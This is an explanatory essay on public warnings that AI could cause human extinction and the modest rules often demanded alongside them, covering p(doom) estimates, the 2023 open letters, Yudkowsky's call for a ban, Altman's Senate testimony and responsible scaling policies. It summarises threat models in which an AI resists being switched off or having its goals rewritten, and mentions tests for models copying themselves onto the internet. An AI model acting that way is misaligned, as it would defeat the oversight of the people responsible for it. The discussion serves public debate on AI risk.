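# Warning of human extinction while asking for modest AI rules

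## The warning, the demand and the gap between them

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans, with or without a probability attached. Researchers have made such statements to one another for years. The warnings reached a much larger public in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post had drawn over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The post spread faster because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed him.

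Most people who issue such a warning also make a demand, meaning a law, treaty or other action that they want governments or companies to adopt. The demand is often small. A common one is a disclosure rule, which requires AI developers to publish safety plans or test results, or to report incidents, but does not forbid them to build anything. Some listeners conclude that a person who asks for so little cannot really believe that AI could end the human race. Others worry that a demand as big as the danger, such as a worldwide ban, might sound so extreme that nobody would listen to the warning either.

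### Why extinction, and how likely

Most of these speakers fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the question for two decades, sets out the reasoning. Machines can surpass human ability, and quickly. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing of the game to far beyond any human player in three days. Companies want AI that can carry out long and complicated tasks, which requires skill at overcoming obstacles. For almost any goal, being switched off or having the goal rewritten is an obstacle, while control of resources is a help. The system could therefore resist its makers without any malice. It would do no harm if it had the right goals, but developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They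 train it until its behaviour looks right, and can only guess at the goals it has acquired. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but also gave them a taste for junk food. Developers can correct a weak system that has the wrong goals. With a superintelligence they may get no second attempt, and humans would then have to compete for resources with a system more capable than they are.

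Another broad route is for people to use powerful AI to make biological or other weapons. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes both routes and notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of its day incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The argument from superintelligence is about machines that nobody has built yet, but insiders have grown more nervous about how soon somebody might. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined that company's board in September 2026, then saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

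Insiders call their guess at the probability of such a catastrophe p(doom), and the guesses run from almost nothing to near certainty. At the low end, Scribner quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs his own AI company, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust"; at the high end, Scribner lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Most of the figures in recent headlines fall between these. On 8 September 2026 Hubinger wrote "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which Shendruk (2026) took as her starting point in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said about 15% in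 2023, and she was trying to be optimistic, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). In September 2026 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, according to the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). MIRI's research leadership would say above 90% without an aggressive policy response.

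These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's has a deadline and Irving's has none. Williams and MIRI assume that governments do little, so their figures depend partly on a judgment about policy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave Axios a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Even careful readers can confuse the details, as Shendruk does when she quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later has him predicting doom by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has at different times said 10% within twenty years, more than 50% (in April 2024) and 10% to 20% (in August 2026). The last time, he added that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk objects that the numbers look like measurements but have no data behind them, and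 she is right that their precision is unwarranted. Her objection is weaker against the warning itself, because someone who cannot tell whether the chance is 5% or 50% cannot say that it is negligible.

Surveys also capture the views of researchers who don't make headlines. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with estimates from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose mean beforehand was 50.5%, which mostly reflects who attends such events. In Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half put the chance at 10% or more, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), though her team has worded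 the question in several ways, which may account for some of the rise. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and the centre concluded that existential threat was not their main worry. This is compatible with the other surveys, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still think first of a nearer problem.

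### The ladder of demands

What might one ask for, given such beliefs? The main proposals form a rough ladder, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Disclosure. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) publish their safety plans and test results and report incidents.
2. Outside audits. Somebody whom the developer does not control checks that the published plans are adequate, or at least that the developer follows them.
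3. Liability. The developer pays for the harm its models do. No court can collect damages after an extinction, so this works only by making companies careful about smaller accidents on the way.
4. Licensing. A developer needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model above some level of capability, and the government may refuse.
5. A temporary pause. Every developer stops building more capable models for a set time, or until some condition holds.
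6. A treaty ban. States agree to forbid superintelligence and to check on one another, for instance by keeping track of the specialised chips that training requires.

The measures on the first three rungs leave the developer free to build. Licensing lets a government stop a particular project, and a pause or a ban stops all of them. The rungs are ordered by how much each measure forbids, which is only loosely related to how much good it does. A thorough audit might do more good than a pause that many countries ignore.

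A proportionate demand is one that would, by the speaker's own account, remove most of the danger warned of. Which demand meets that standard depends on the speaker. For someone convinced that good tests would catch a dangerous model in time, mandatory audits might be enough. A January 2026 essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* argues instead that the main thing to do is to ban the development of more powerful AI internationally, and that "other mitigations may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level". In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. At the other extreme, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of experts signed in 2023, calls for making the risk of extinction a global priority but asks for no law.

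### The mismatch charge

The argument that a small demand discredits a large warning can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The speaker says that AI could well kill everyone.
2. Anyone who believed this, and had thought about it, would make a proportionate demand.
3. The speaker asks for much less.
4. Therefore the speaker does not believe the warning, or has not thought it through, or wants more than the public demand lets on.

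Nate Soares of MIRI has made this kind of charge about California's 2024 AI safety bill. The conclusion has three branches because the premises can fit together in three ways, and people who make the charge do not always say which they mean.

The first possibility is that the speaker is lying, and those who make this accusation usually suggest a motive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins with the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to answer bad findings by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies use a new tactic, flooding the public with possible future risks. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could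 value Anthropic at two trillion dollars, and Axios found that many people read it as either fear marketing or a blunder.

Alexander replies that researchers with no company to promote are as worried as those who have one, and that Amodei was already debating the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This rules out the idea that Amodei invented the fear to sell Anthropic's models, but leaves open whether a company may find a sincere, long-held fear convenient. Alexander also mentions what he takes to be the most popular suspicion, regulatory capture, in which a big company talks up the danger so that the state will shut out its smaller rivals. But a company with that plan would ask for licensing or something similar, and a mild disclosure rule would do little to help it. The size of a demand can't be evidence of bad faith if a small one is taken as proof of bluffing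 and a large one as proof of scheming.

The second possibility is that the speaker is sincere but has not followed the belief to its consequences. Axios suggests how this could happen. Inside a laboratory, "10%" may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas outside it, nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. A researcher used to the shorthand may never have asked what a literal 10% risk would require. Hinton's remark about wild guesses is consistent with this, because people seldom reorganise their politics around a gut feeling.

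In the third branch, the speaker is hiding the real demand, and the small one is a first instalment. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published in The New American, the magazine of the hard-right John Birch Society, Dragu (2026) asks whether the warnings are an excuse for global control. Even without a conspiracy, someone who privately wants a treaty but publicly backs a reporting law gives this suspicion some basis, whatever their reason for holding back.

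All three branches depend on the second premise, which is the weak one. A sincere and thoughtful speaker might believe that a large measure would backfire. Anthropic has written that slowing AI down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up might leave everyone less safe. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, quotes the passage and dismisses it as wishful thinking that does not really call for a pause. He is right that the passage does not demand a pause, but it does give a reason for not demanding one. A speaker might also want a large measure but settle for a modest one because they think the large one has no chance.

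A small demand is weaker evidence of insincerity if sincere speakers often make small demands too, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a speaker is sincere, and that 50% of sincere speakers and 90% of insincere ones make small demands. Out of 50 sincere and 50 insincere speakers, 25 and 45 respectively would make small demands. Since 25 of those 70 are sincere, hearing a small demand should lower the observer's probability of sincerity from 50% to about 36%. If 80% of sincere speakers made small demands, for tactical reasons, the numbers would be 40 and 45, and the probability would fall only to about 47%.

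The strength of the charge therefore depends on how often honest people ask for little, which is what the two sides disagree about. Asking for little as a tactic also makes large demands weaker evidence of sincerity. In the first case, a large demand would raise the probability of sincerity to 83%. In the second, where one insincere speaker in ten still makes large demands and only one sincere speaker in five does, it would raise it to 67%. When honest people routinely trim their demands, an observer can learn little from either a large demand or a small one.

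### The opposite worry

The fear on the other side has the same form:

1. The danger is extinction, so a proportionate demand is likely to be enormous.
2. Audiences dismiss demands that lie far outside what they consider reasonable.
3. When they dismiss the demand, they also discount the warning that came with it.
4. Therefore a demand as large as the danger loses both.

The second premise is about the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose at a given time without being dismissed. The term comes from Joseph Overton, who worked at a think tank in Michigan. The range moves, so a policy that is unmentionable one year can become a bill the next.

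Some of the people involved act on this worry. The Center for AI Safety says it kept its statement short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and are more frightened in private. However, Coxon is describing people who soften their warnings rather than their demands. This narrows the gap by making the danger look small, so that a small demand looks sensible.

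Two surveys give some indication of where the window stood in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. A disclosure rule, which slows nothing by itself, falls short of what either group said it wanted, while a ban goes further than the American public wanted. But a proposal can get a hearing, and so fall within the window, without majority support. A senator can propose a ban on superintelligence and still convene his colleagues for a briefing on it. The third premise is harder to judge from polls. People might reject a treaty and come away more worried than before.

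### Comparing two demands

Suppose the worry is correct and a large demand has a poor chance. It may still be the better bet. In this example too the numbers are invented. A disclosure rule has a 40% chance of adoption and would cut the danger by 2% of its size. A treaty would cut the danger by 60% of its size, with an unknown chance of adoption q. Write D for the probability of extinction if governments adopt neither. The expected reduction in risk is

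disclosure: 0.40 × 0.02 × D = 0.008 × D

treaty: q × 0.60 × D

The treaty does better when q exceeds 0.008 / 0.60, or about 1.3%. D appears on both sides and cancels, so p(doom) gives no reason, on risk alone, to prefer either the treaty or the disclosure rule. Khan, at 15%, and MIRI, at 90%, would have to rank the two demands the same way if they agreed on what each would achieve and on its chance of adoption.

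The result depends mainly on the 2% figure. If disclosure cut the danger by 10%, perhaps because the published incidents would persuade legislators to pass something stronger, the treaty would need a chance of about 6.7%. Defenders of small demands often have such later legislation in mind, and the calculation should include it.

The size of the danger matters again once the measures have drawbacks. Suppose the disclosure rule has none, while the treaty, if adopted, causes losses equal to 3% of everything extinction would destroy, including the loss of medicines and growth that the forbidden systems might have brought. If D is 50%, the treaty removes 30 percentage points of danger for a loss of 3, and it beats disclosure when its chance of adoption exceeds about 1.5%. If D is 10%, it removes 6 points for the same loss, and the threshold rises to about 2.7%. At 5% the gain and the loss are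 equal, so no chance of adoption makes the treaty worth asking for. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can therefore sincerely prefer small measures, but someone who says 50% needs another reason, such as a belief that the treaty would fail or that nobody would sign it.

A speaker can also make both demands, an option the sum leaves out. Suppose campaigning for the treaty scared legislators and cut the chance of the disclosure rule from 40% to 20%. Asking for both would still reduce expected risk more than asking for the rule alone if the treaty's chance were better than about 0.7%. The case against asking for both is stronger if the damage spreads beyond one bill and the speaker can't persuade anyone of anything for years.

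### Costly signals

When a demand reveals little about whether a speaker believes their own warning, an observer can look at what the speaker has given up. Issuing a warning is equally easy for sincere and insincere speakers, but resigning from a well-paid job is not. Someone who believes the work may kill everyone has a reason to leave that outweighs the salary, while a pretender would lose the salary for nothing. Pretenders seldom make such sacrifices, so making one is evidence of belief. Economists call this a costly signal.

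Alexander collects several examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though the refusal could have cost him two million dollars in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. In the earlier example, a small demand lowered the observer's estimate that the speaker was sincere to 36%. If one sincere speaker in ten would resign over the danger and one insincere speaker in a hundred would (these numbers are also invented), a resignation would raise that estimate to about 85%, more than undoing the effect of the demand.

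A signal is only as strong as the sender's net loss from sending it. A resignation can bring fame, a book or a new organisation to run, and 110 million views have some value. Demands can also carry a risk of loss, depending on who makes them. A company that asks for a treaty banning its own next product risks its revenue, so the request is strong evidence of belief. The same request is weak evidence from a campaign group whose donors already want the ban, because the group risks very little by asking and may lose more by asking for less.

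None of this bears on whether the warning is true. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) grants that the insiders mean what they say and that it is more than marketing hype, but he doesn't think their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to believe them. If Anyone Builds It, a site that argues for the danger, similarly reasons that whether talking about a danger is profitable doesn't affect whether it is real, and that finding out requires examining the arguments about AI.

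## The open letters of 2023

Three short texts appeared within about ten weeks in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those that describe greater danger do not necessarily ask for more. The text that warns of extinction most directly makes no demands, and it is the one that the heads of the AI companies signed.

### A pause of six months

The earliest letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. Its signatories warned that laboratories were locked in "an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They raised most of the dangers as questions, asking whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda or take over all the jobs, and whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace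 us" and risk losing control of civilisation. Being replaced could well mean extinction, but the letter does not use that word or give any probability. Someone who cared only about propaganda or jobs could sign it in good conscience.

The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue. In a follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that the computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold and would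 affect only "a very small pool of actors".

During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption.

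That safety standard is a far bigger demand than the six-month pause. The signatories also wrote that nobody should develop powerful systems without well-justified confidence that the risks are manageable. By that reasoning, the pause should have continued if the experts had reached September without knowing how to meet the standard. The institute did not press the point. It told people who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that, but it also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It argued that a pause could help to channel the political will for that work.

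By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, had signed, as had Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and MIRI's Nate Soares. Not all signatories wanted exactly what the letter asked for. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records a US Senate hearing in May at which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI companies, explained that he had signed "spiritually, not literally". He thought a pause in training was unrealistic and had wanted to draw attention to the problems. He favoured having someone outside the company review a product before it was released to a hundred million users. Anyone who judged his views by his signature would therefore have overestimated what he wanted.

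### Yudkowsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that it was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little". He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He gave no percentage, but he called this "the obvious thing that would happen" rather than a remote possibility.

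His demand was on the same scale. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of each chip. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

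Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a smaller demand would not help. AI had taken more than sixty years to get where it was, and making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, which is sixty times as long as a six-month pause. Researchers also could not learn by failing and trying again, as engineers normally do, because the first serious failure would kill them. Nobody had a plan that could be completed in six months, though he wrote that he would back one if it existed.

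These reasons show that six months would not be enough by itself, but they leave open whether a short pause could lead to a longer one, as the institute hoped. Yudkowsky's answer to that hope was political. He argued that a demand as large as his could pass only if policymakers realised that business as usual would kill their own children, and that people who had just heard of the danger and sensibly said "maybe we should not" deserved an honest account of what stopping would take. Telling them that a six-month moratorium would fix the problem made the danger look smaller than he believed it was. This reverses the worry about the Overton window, since in his view the small demand discredits the warning.

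Yudkowsky wrote that he respected everyone who had signed and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. He did not accuse the signatories of insincerity. He and Soares, his colleague at MIRI, a small organisation, both feared extinction, but only Soares signed.

Yudkowsky did not expect to get what he asked for either. In a note of 31 March he wrote that he expected everyone to die, and that he had set out what a coalition of nuclear powers could do if enough people ever decided they would rather live. Asking for it was still reasonable given his views, because he thought the modest measure would remove almost none of the danger.

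The reception of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* gives some evidence on whether audiences dismiss a very large demand. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the article had come up at a White House press briefing, so people in power had at least heard of it. But another reader there was alarmed that a prominent member of the community was calling for pre-emptive strikes, including against nuclear powers. Yudkowsky had to spend part of the next two days explaining himself. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about the treaty's downsides so that opponents could argue it was not worth it. He said he had proposed destroying a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but had not proposed nuclear strikes or attacking countries merely for refusing to sign. He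 granted that striking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary, though he pointed to Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. His demand drew attention, but some of that attention went to airstrikes rather than AI. MIRI later drafted its own treaty.

### Twenty-two words

The third text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. In a single sentence, its signatories call on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date and does not explain how the extinction would come about.

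Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which included the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The March letter had asked for a good deal more, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) pointed out that it had attracted no executives from the major AI companies.

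Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had left out policy on purpose. He told the New York Times that the organisers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because such a list "dilutes the message". *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the particular risks or how to prevent them. Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their fears only in private. In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped it would move the risk "further into the overton window".

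The center published the warning and left the demand for later, since an enormous demand may discredit the warning attached to it. If the aim was to make extinction respectable as a topic, the list of signatories suggests that it worked. But it was hard to tell from a signature what the person wanted done. Someone campaigning for a permanent ban and a chief executive planning his next model could both sign, and probably both did. The comparison with nuclear war suggests large measures, such as treaties and inspectors, and Hendrycks said in the press release that future AI would need "the same level of effort", but signing the statement committed nobody to that.

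Some readers who didn't suspect anyone's motives still found this unsatisfactory. A professor of AI complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to alarm people and that the organisers should have been more specific. Fortune (2026) later made much the same complaint about Jacob Coxon, whose post suggested no new legislation.

### "Shut down their data centres"

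On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* whether the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. If so, they wrote, the industry leaders among them "should immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination. Without concluding that anyone was lying, they supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. In that case, they argued, the harms AI was already doing deserved priority.

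Their inference depends on when the danger is expected, and the statement gives no date. A person who expects the danger in ten years can run a data centre today without contradiction, but it is harder to see why that person would work to shorten the ten years. The usual explanation is that rivals would carry on regardless. This has some force against a request that one company close down, since Google would still have had its computers if OpenAI had switched off its own in May 2023.

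In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues asked, if superintelligence posed a plausible existential risk, "Why not preemptively bomb data centers and outlaw GPUs?" They suspected that most AI researchers would not want this, and concluded that these researchers recognise "at some level" that extinction is a distant likelihood. One of the four was a vice president at Google, so the companies did not all take the same position.

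Yudkowsky had already asked in TIME for something very close to bombing data centres, so at least one believer accepted the consequence that was supposed to be absurd. Rejecting that consequence doesn't show disbelief either. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer in Katja Grace's 2023 survey, might think that risk far too high and still oppose bombing data centres because it could start a war.

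Another part of their essay gives a sincere person a better reason to ask for only modest rules. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligence could not do without people until mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without human labour, and people could intervene at each major step in that direction. Someone convinced by this argument could support research now and leave drastic measures until one of those steps was near. But that person would probably also think extinction unlikely, as Richards and colleagues do, so it would be odd for them to sign a statement that ranks it with nuclear war.

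The warning also raised questions about motives. The Los Angeles Times recalled a March column in which Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's job. The warning had reached possible customers. *Test for humans*, in the Christian Science Monitor, cites a June 2023 survey in which 42% of chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five or ten years. This does not establish that any of them bought more AI as a result, which the marketing theory requires.

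The other suspicion was that the executives wanted to influence the law. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity about danger might be connected with their calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had asked for rules before, and had gained a say when legislators wrote them. Lazar and colleagues also thought the industry leaders' proposed interventions would "further cement their power". They distrusted people who wanted both to profit from bringing fire and to be "trusted as the firefighters".

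The request that best fits this second suspicion is one that Altman had made two weeks before the statement.

### The licence and the lobbying

Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. These proposals went further than any disclosure rule. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the committee to "plead with us to regulate them".

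Altman's warning was much vaguer than his demand. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus remarked that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), the written version, refers to capabilities that could be destabilising for public safety and national security but does not mention extinction.

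In May 2023 Altman asked senators for licensing, a substantial demand, but hardly mentioned extinction. He then warned the public about extinction without asking for any rules. Considered together, the two statements leave a smaller gap between warning and demand than critics found. Licensing might even be proportionate to the warning, if the tests would catch a dangerous model and the agency would be willing to refuse it a license.

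Licensing may also have served OpenAI's interests. Marcus told the same hearing that rules could become greenwashing that did nothing except "keep out the little players". Altman said that he wanted to avoid this. He thought the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with a lighter regime for small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use). He suggested a threshold based on computing power or, better, on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. Such a threshold would spare beginners but still cover any newcomer that grew large enough to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. Altman also hoped to build on standards that OpenAI had itself developed. However, not every incumbent wanted licensing. IBM sent a witness who opposed a new agency.

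On 20 June, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported from documents that OpenAI had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. The draft act sorted AI systems by risk and put tight rules on those in the "high-risk" class. Perrigo found that OpenAI had lobbied to keep its tools out of that class. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, the documents came from freedom of information requests, and amendments OpenAI had proposed appeared in the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June.

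OpenAI argued against some of the heavy regulation proposed in Brussels, which fits badly with the theory that it wanted heavy regulation in order to crush its rivals. Its position also does not strictly contradict what Altman told the Senate. He said that licensing was for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, and that the models of 2023 did not need it. The EU's high-risk class would have covered products already on sale. A person could sincerely fear future systems and still think the European rules for present ones were badly designed.

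However, the two positions together were convenient for OpenAI. Altman supported a rule for systems that nobody had built, while OpenAI resisted one that would soon have cost it money. Blumenthal had described this pattern at the end of the hearing, saying that industries come to Congress and declare themselves "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", though he added that he sensed something more genuine in the witnesses before him.

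### Fears older than the companies

The standard reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing is that the fear is older than the products. The AI researcher David Krueger made this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence published on openparliament.ca. He called the idea of a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns "go back decades" and he had been in the field for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed. Yudkowsky is the obvious example, since Business Insider dates his work on artificial general intelligence to 2001, before either company existed.

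This is a good reply for the researchers, but it defends the idea better than it defends each person who holds it. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Hinton said in June 2023 that he had begun to worry about machines replacing people only "a few months ago". His defence against the charge is that he had just left Google. Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Neither had a model to sell, although a scientist may enjoy the attention that a frightening warning brings.

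The reply is weaker for the executives, because the age of an idea does not explain why the head of a company repeats it in a particular month. Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity dates from 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, so he did not invent the fear to sell ChatGPT. But he then spent eight years working towards the technology he had described. Marcus, a critic of the company, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him. He may well have been right, but sincere people may not notice when a fear starts to be useful to them.

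Krueger granted much of this. He said the chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, and that their motives included "the desire to make tons of money" and the thought that somebody else would build the technology if they did not. He still believed that they were frightened, and that they would like something to step in and defuse the race but wrongly assumed nothing could.

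The pause letter proposed that all the leading laboratories stop together, publicly and verifiably, which would remove much of the excuse that one company's restraint only helps the others. The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories wanted a pause but were held back by competition. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about the letter, Altman answered that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. By his account, then, he rejected a pause that would have disrupted little of his company's work that spring.

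Altman objected to a "calendar clock pause" because he thought what mattered was whether a model passed audits and safety tests. He also did not know what should happen when the six months ran out, or whether everyone would pause for another six. Yudkowsky had criticised the time limit too, but because he wanted a longer pause. One remedy would have been to continue the pause until developers could meet the letter's own standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Altman told the senators that he expected OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would need to stop, but that it had not found anything like that yet. The licences he proposed would have covered developing powerful models as well as releasing them, so an agency could in principle have decided when OpenAI had to stop, but until Congress created one, that decision stayed with the company.

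## The 2023 dispute over whether a tactical demand is a lie

Four months after Altman's testimony, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's own commitment to add safeguards or pause when its models reach stated levels of capability. Within weeks, RSPs had started a dispute among people who all took the risk of extinction seriously.

On 24 October 2023, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They were sure that their colleagues believed the warning of extinction, though critics of the extinction statement had suspected that its signatories did not. They were also sure that many of these colleagues privately wanted all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop, and they objected to their keeping quiet about this while promoting something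 milder.

### What the policies promised

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out the idea behind the policies. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals and was part of Paul Christiano's research centre. It credited Christiano with much of the design.

A developer with a good RSP would decide in advance which test results would show that a model was too dangerous for its current safeguards, and which safeguards such a model would need. It would test regularly for early signs of danger, and pause if a model became that dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Outsiders would have some way to check all this. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help or not deploy the model, even internally. It would also have to protect the model's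 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. For AI that could cause human extinction, METR thought an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

METR hoped that this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where the danger was real. But METR admitted that the science of such tests was very new. It also suggested an exception for a company whose rivals were racing ahead. After trying everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, the company could continue development, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

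Anthropic's first policy was much less complete than this. It named test results that would trigger its third safety level, but mostly left the fourth, for more dangerous models, to be written later. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, called the policy an IOU on the most important questions, though probably an acceptable one.

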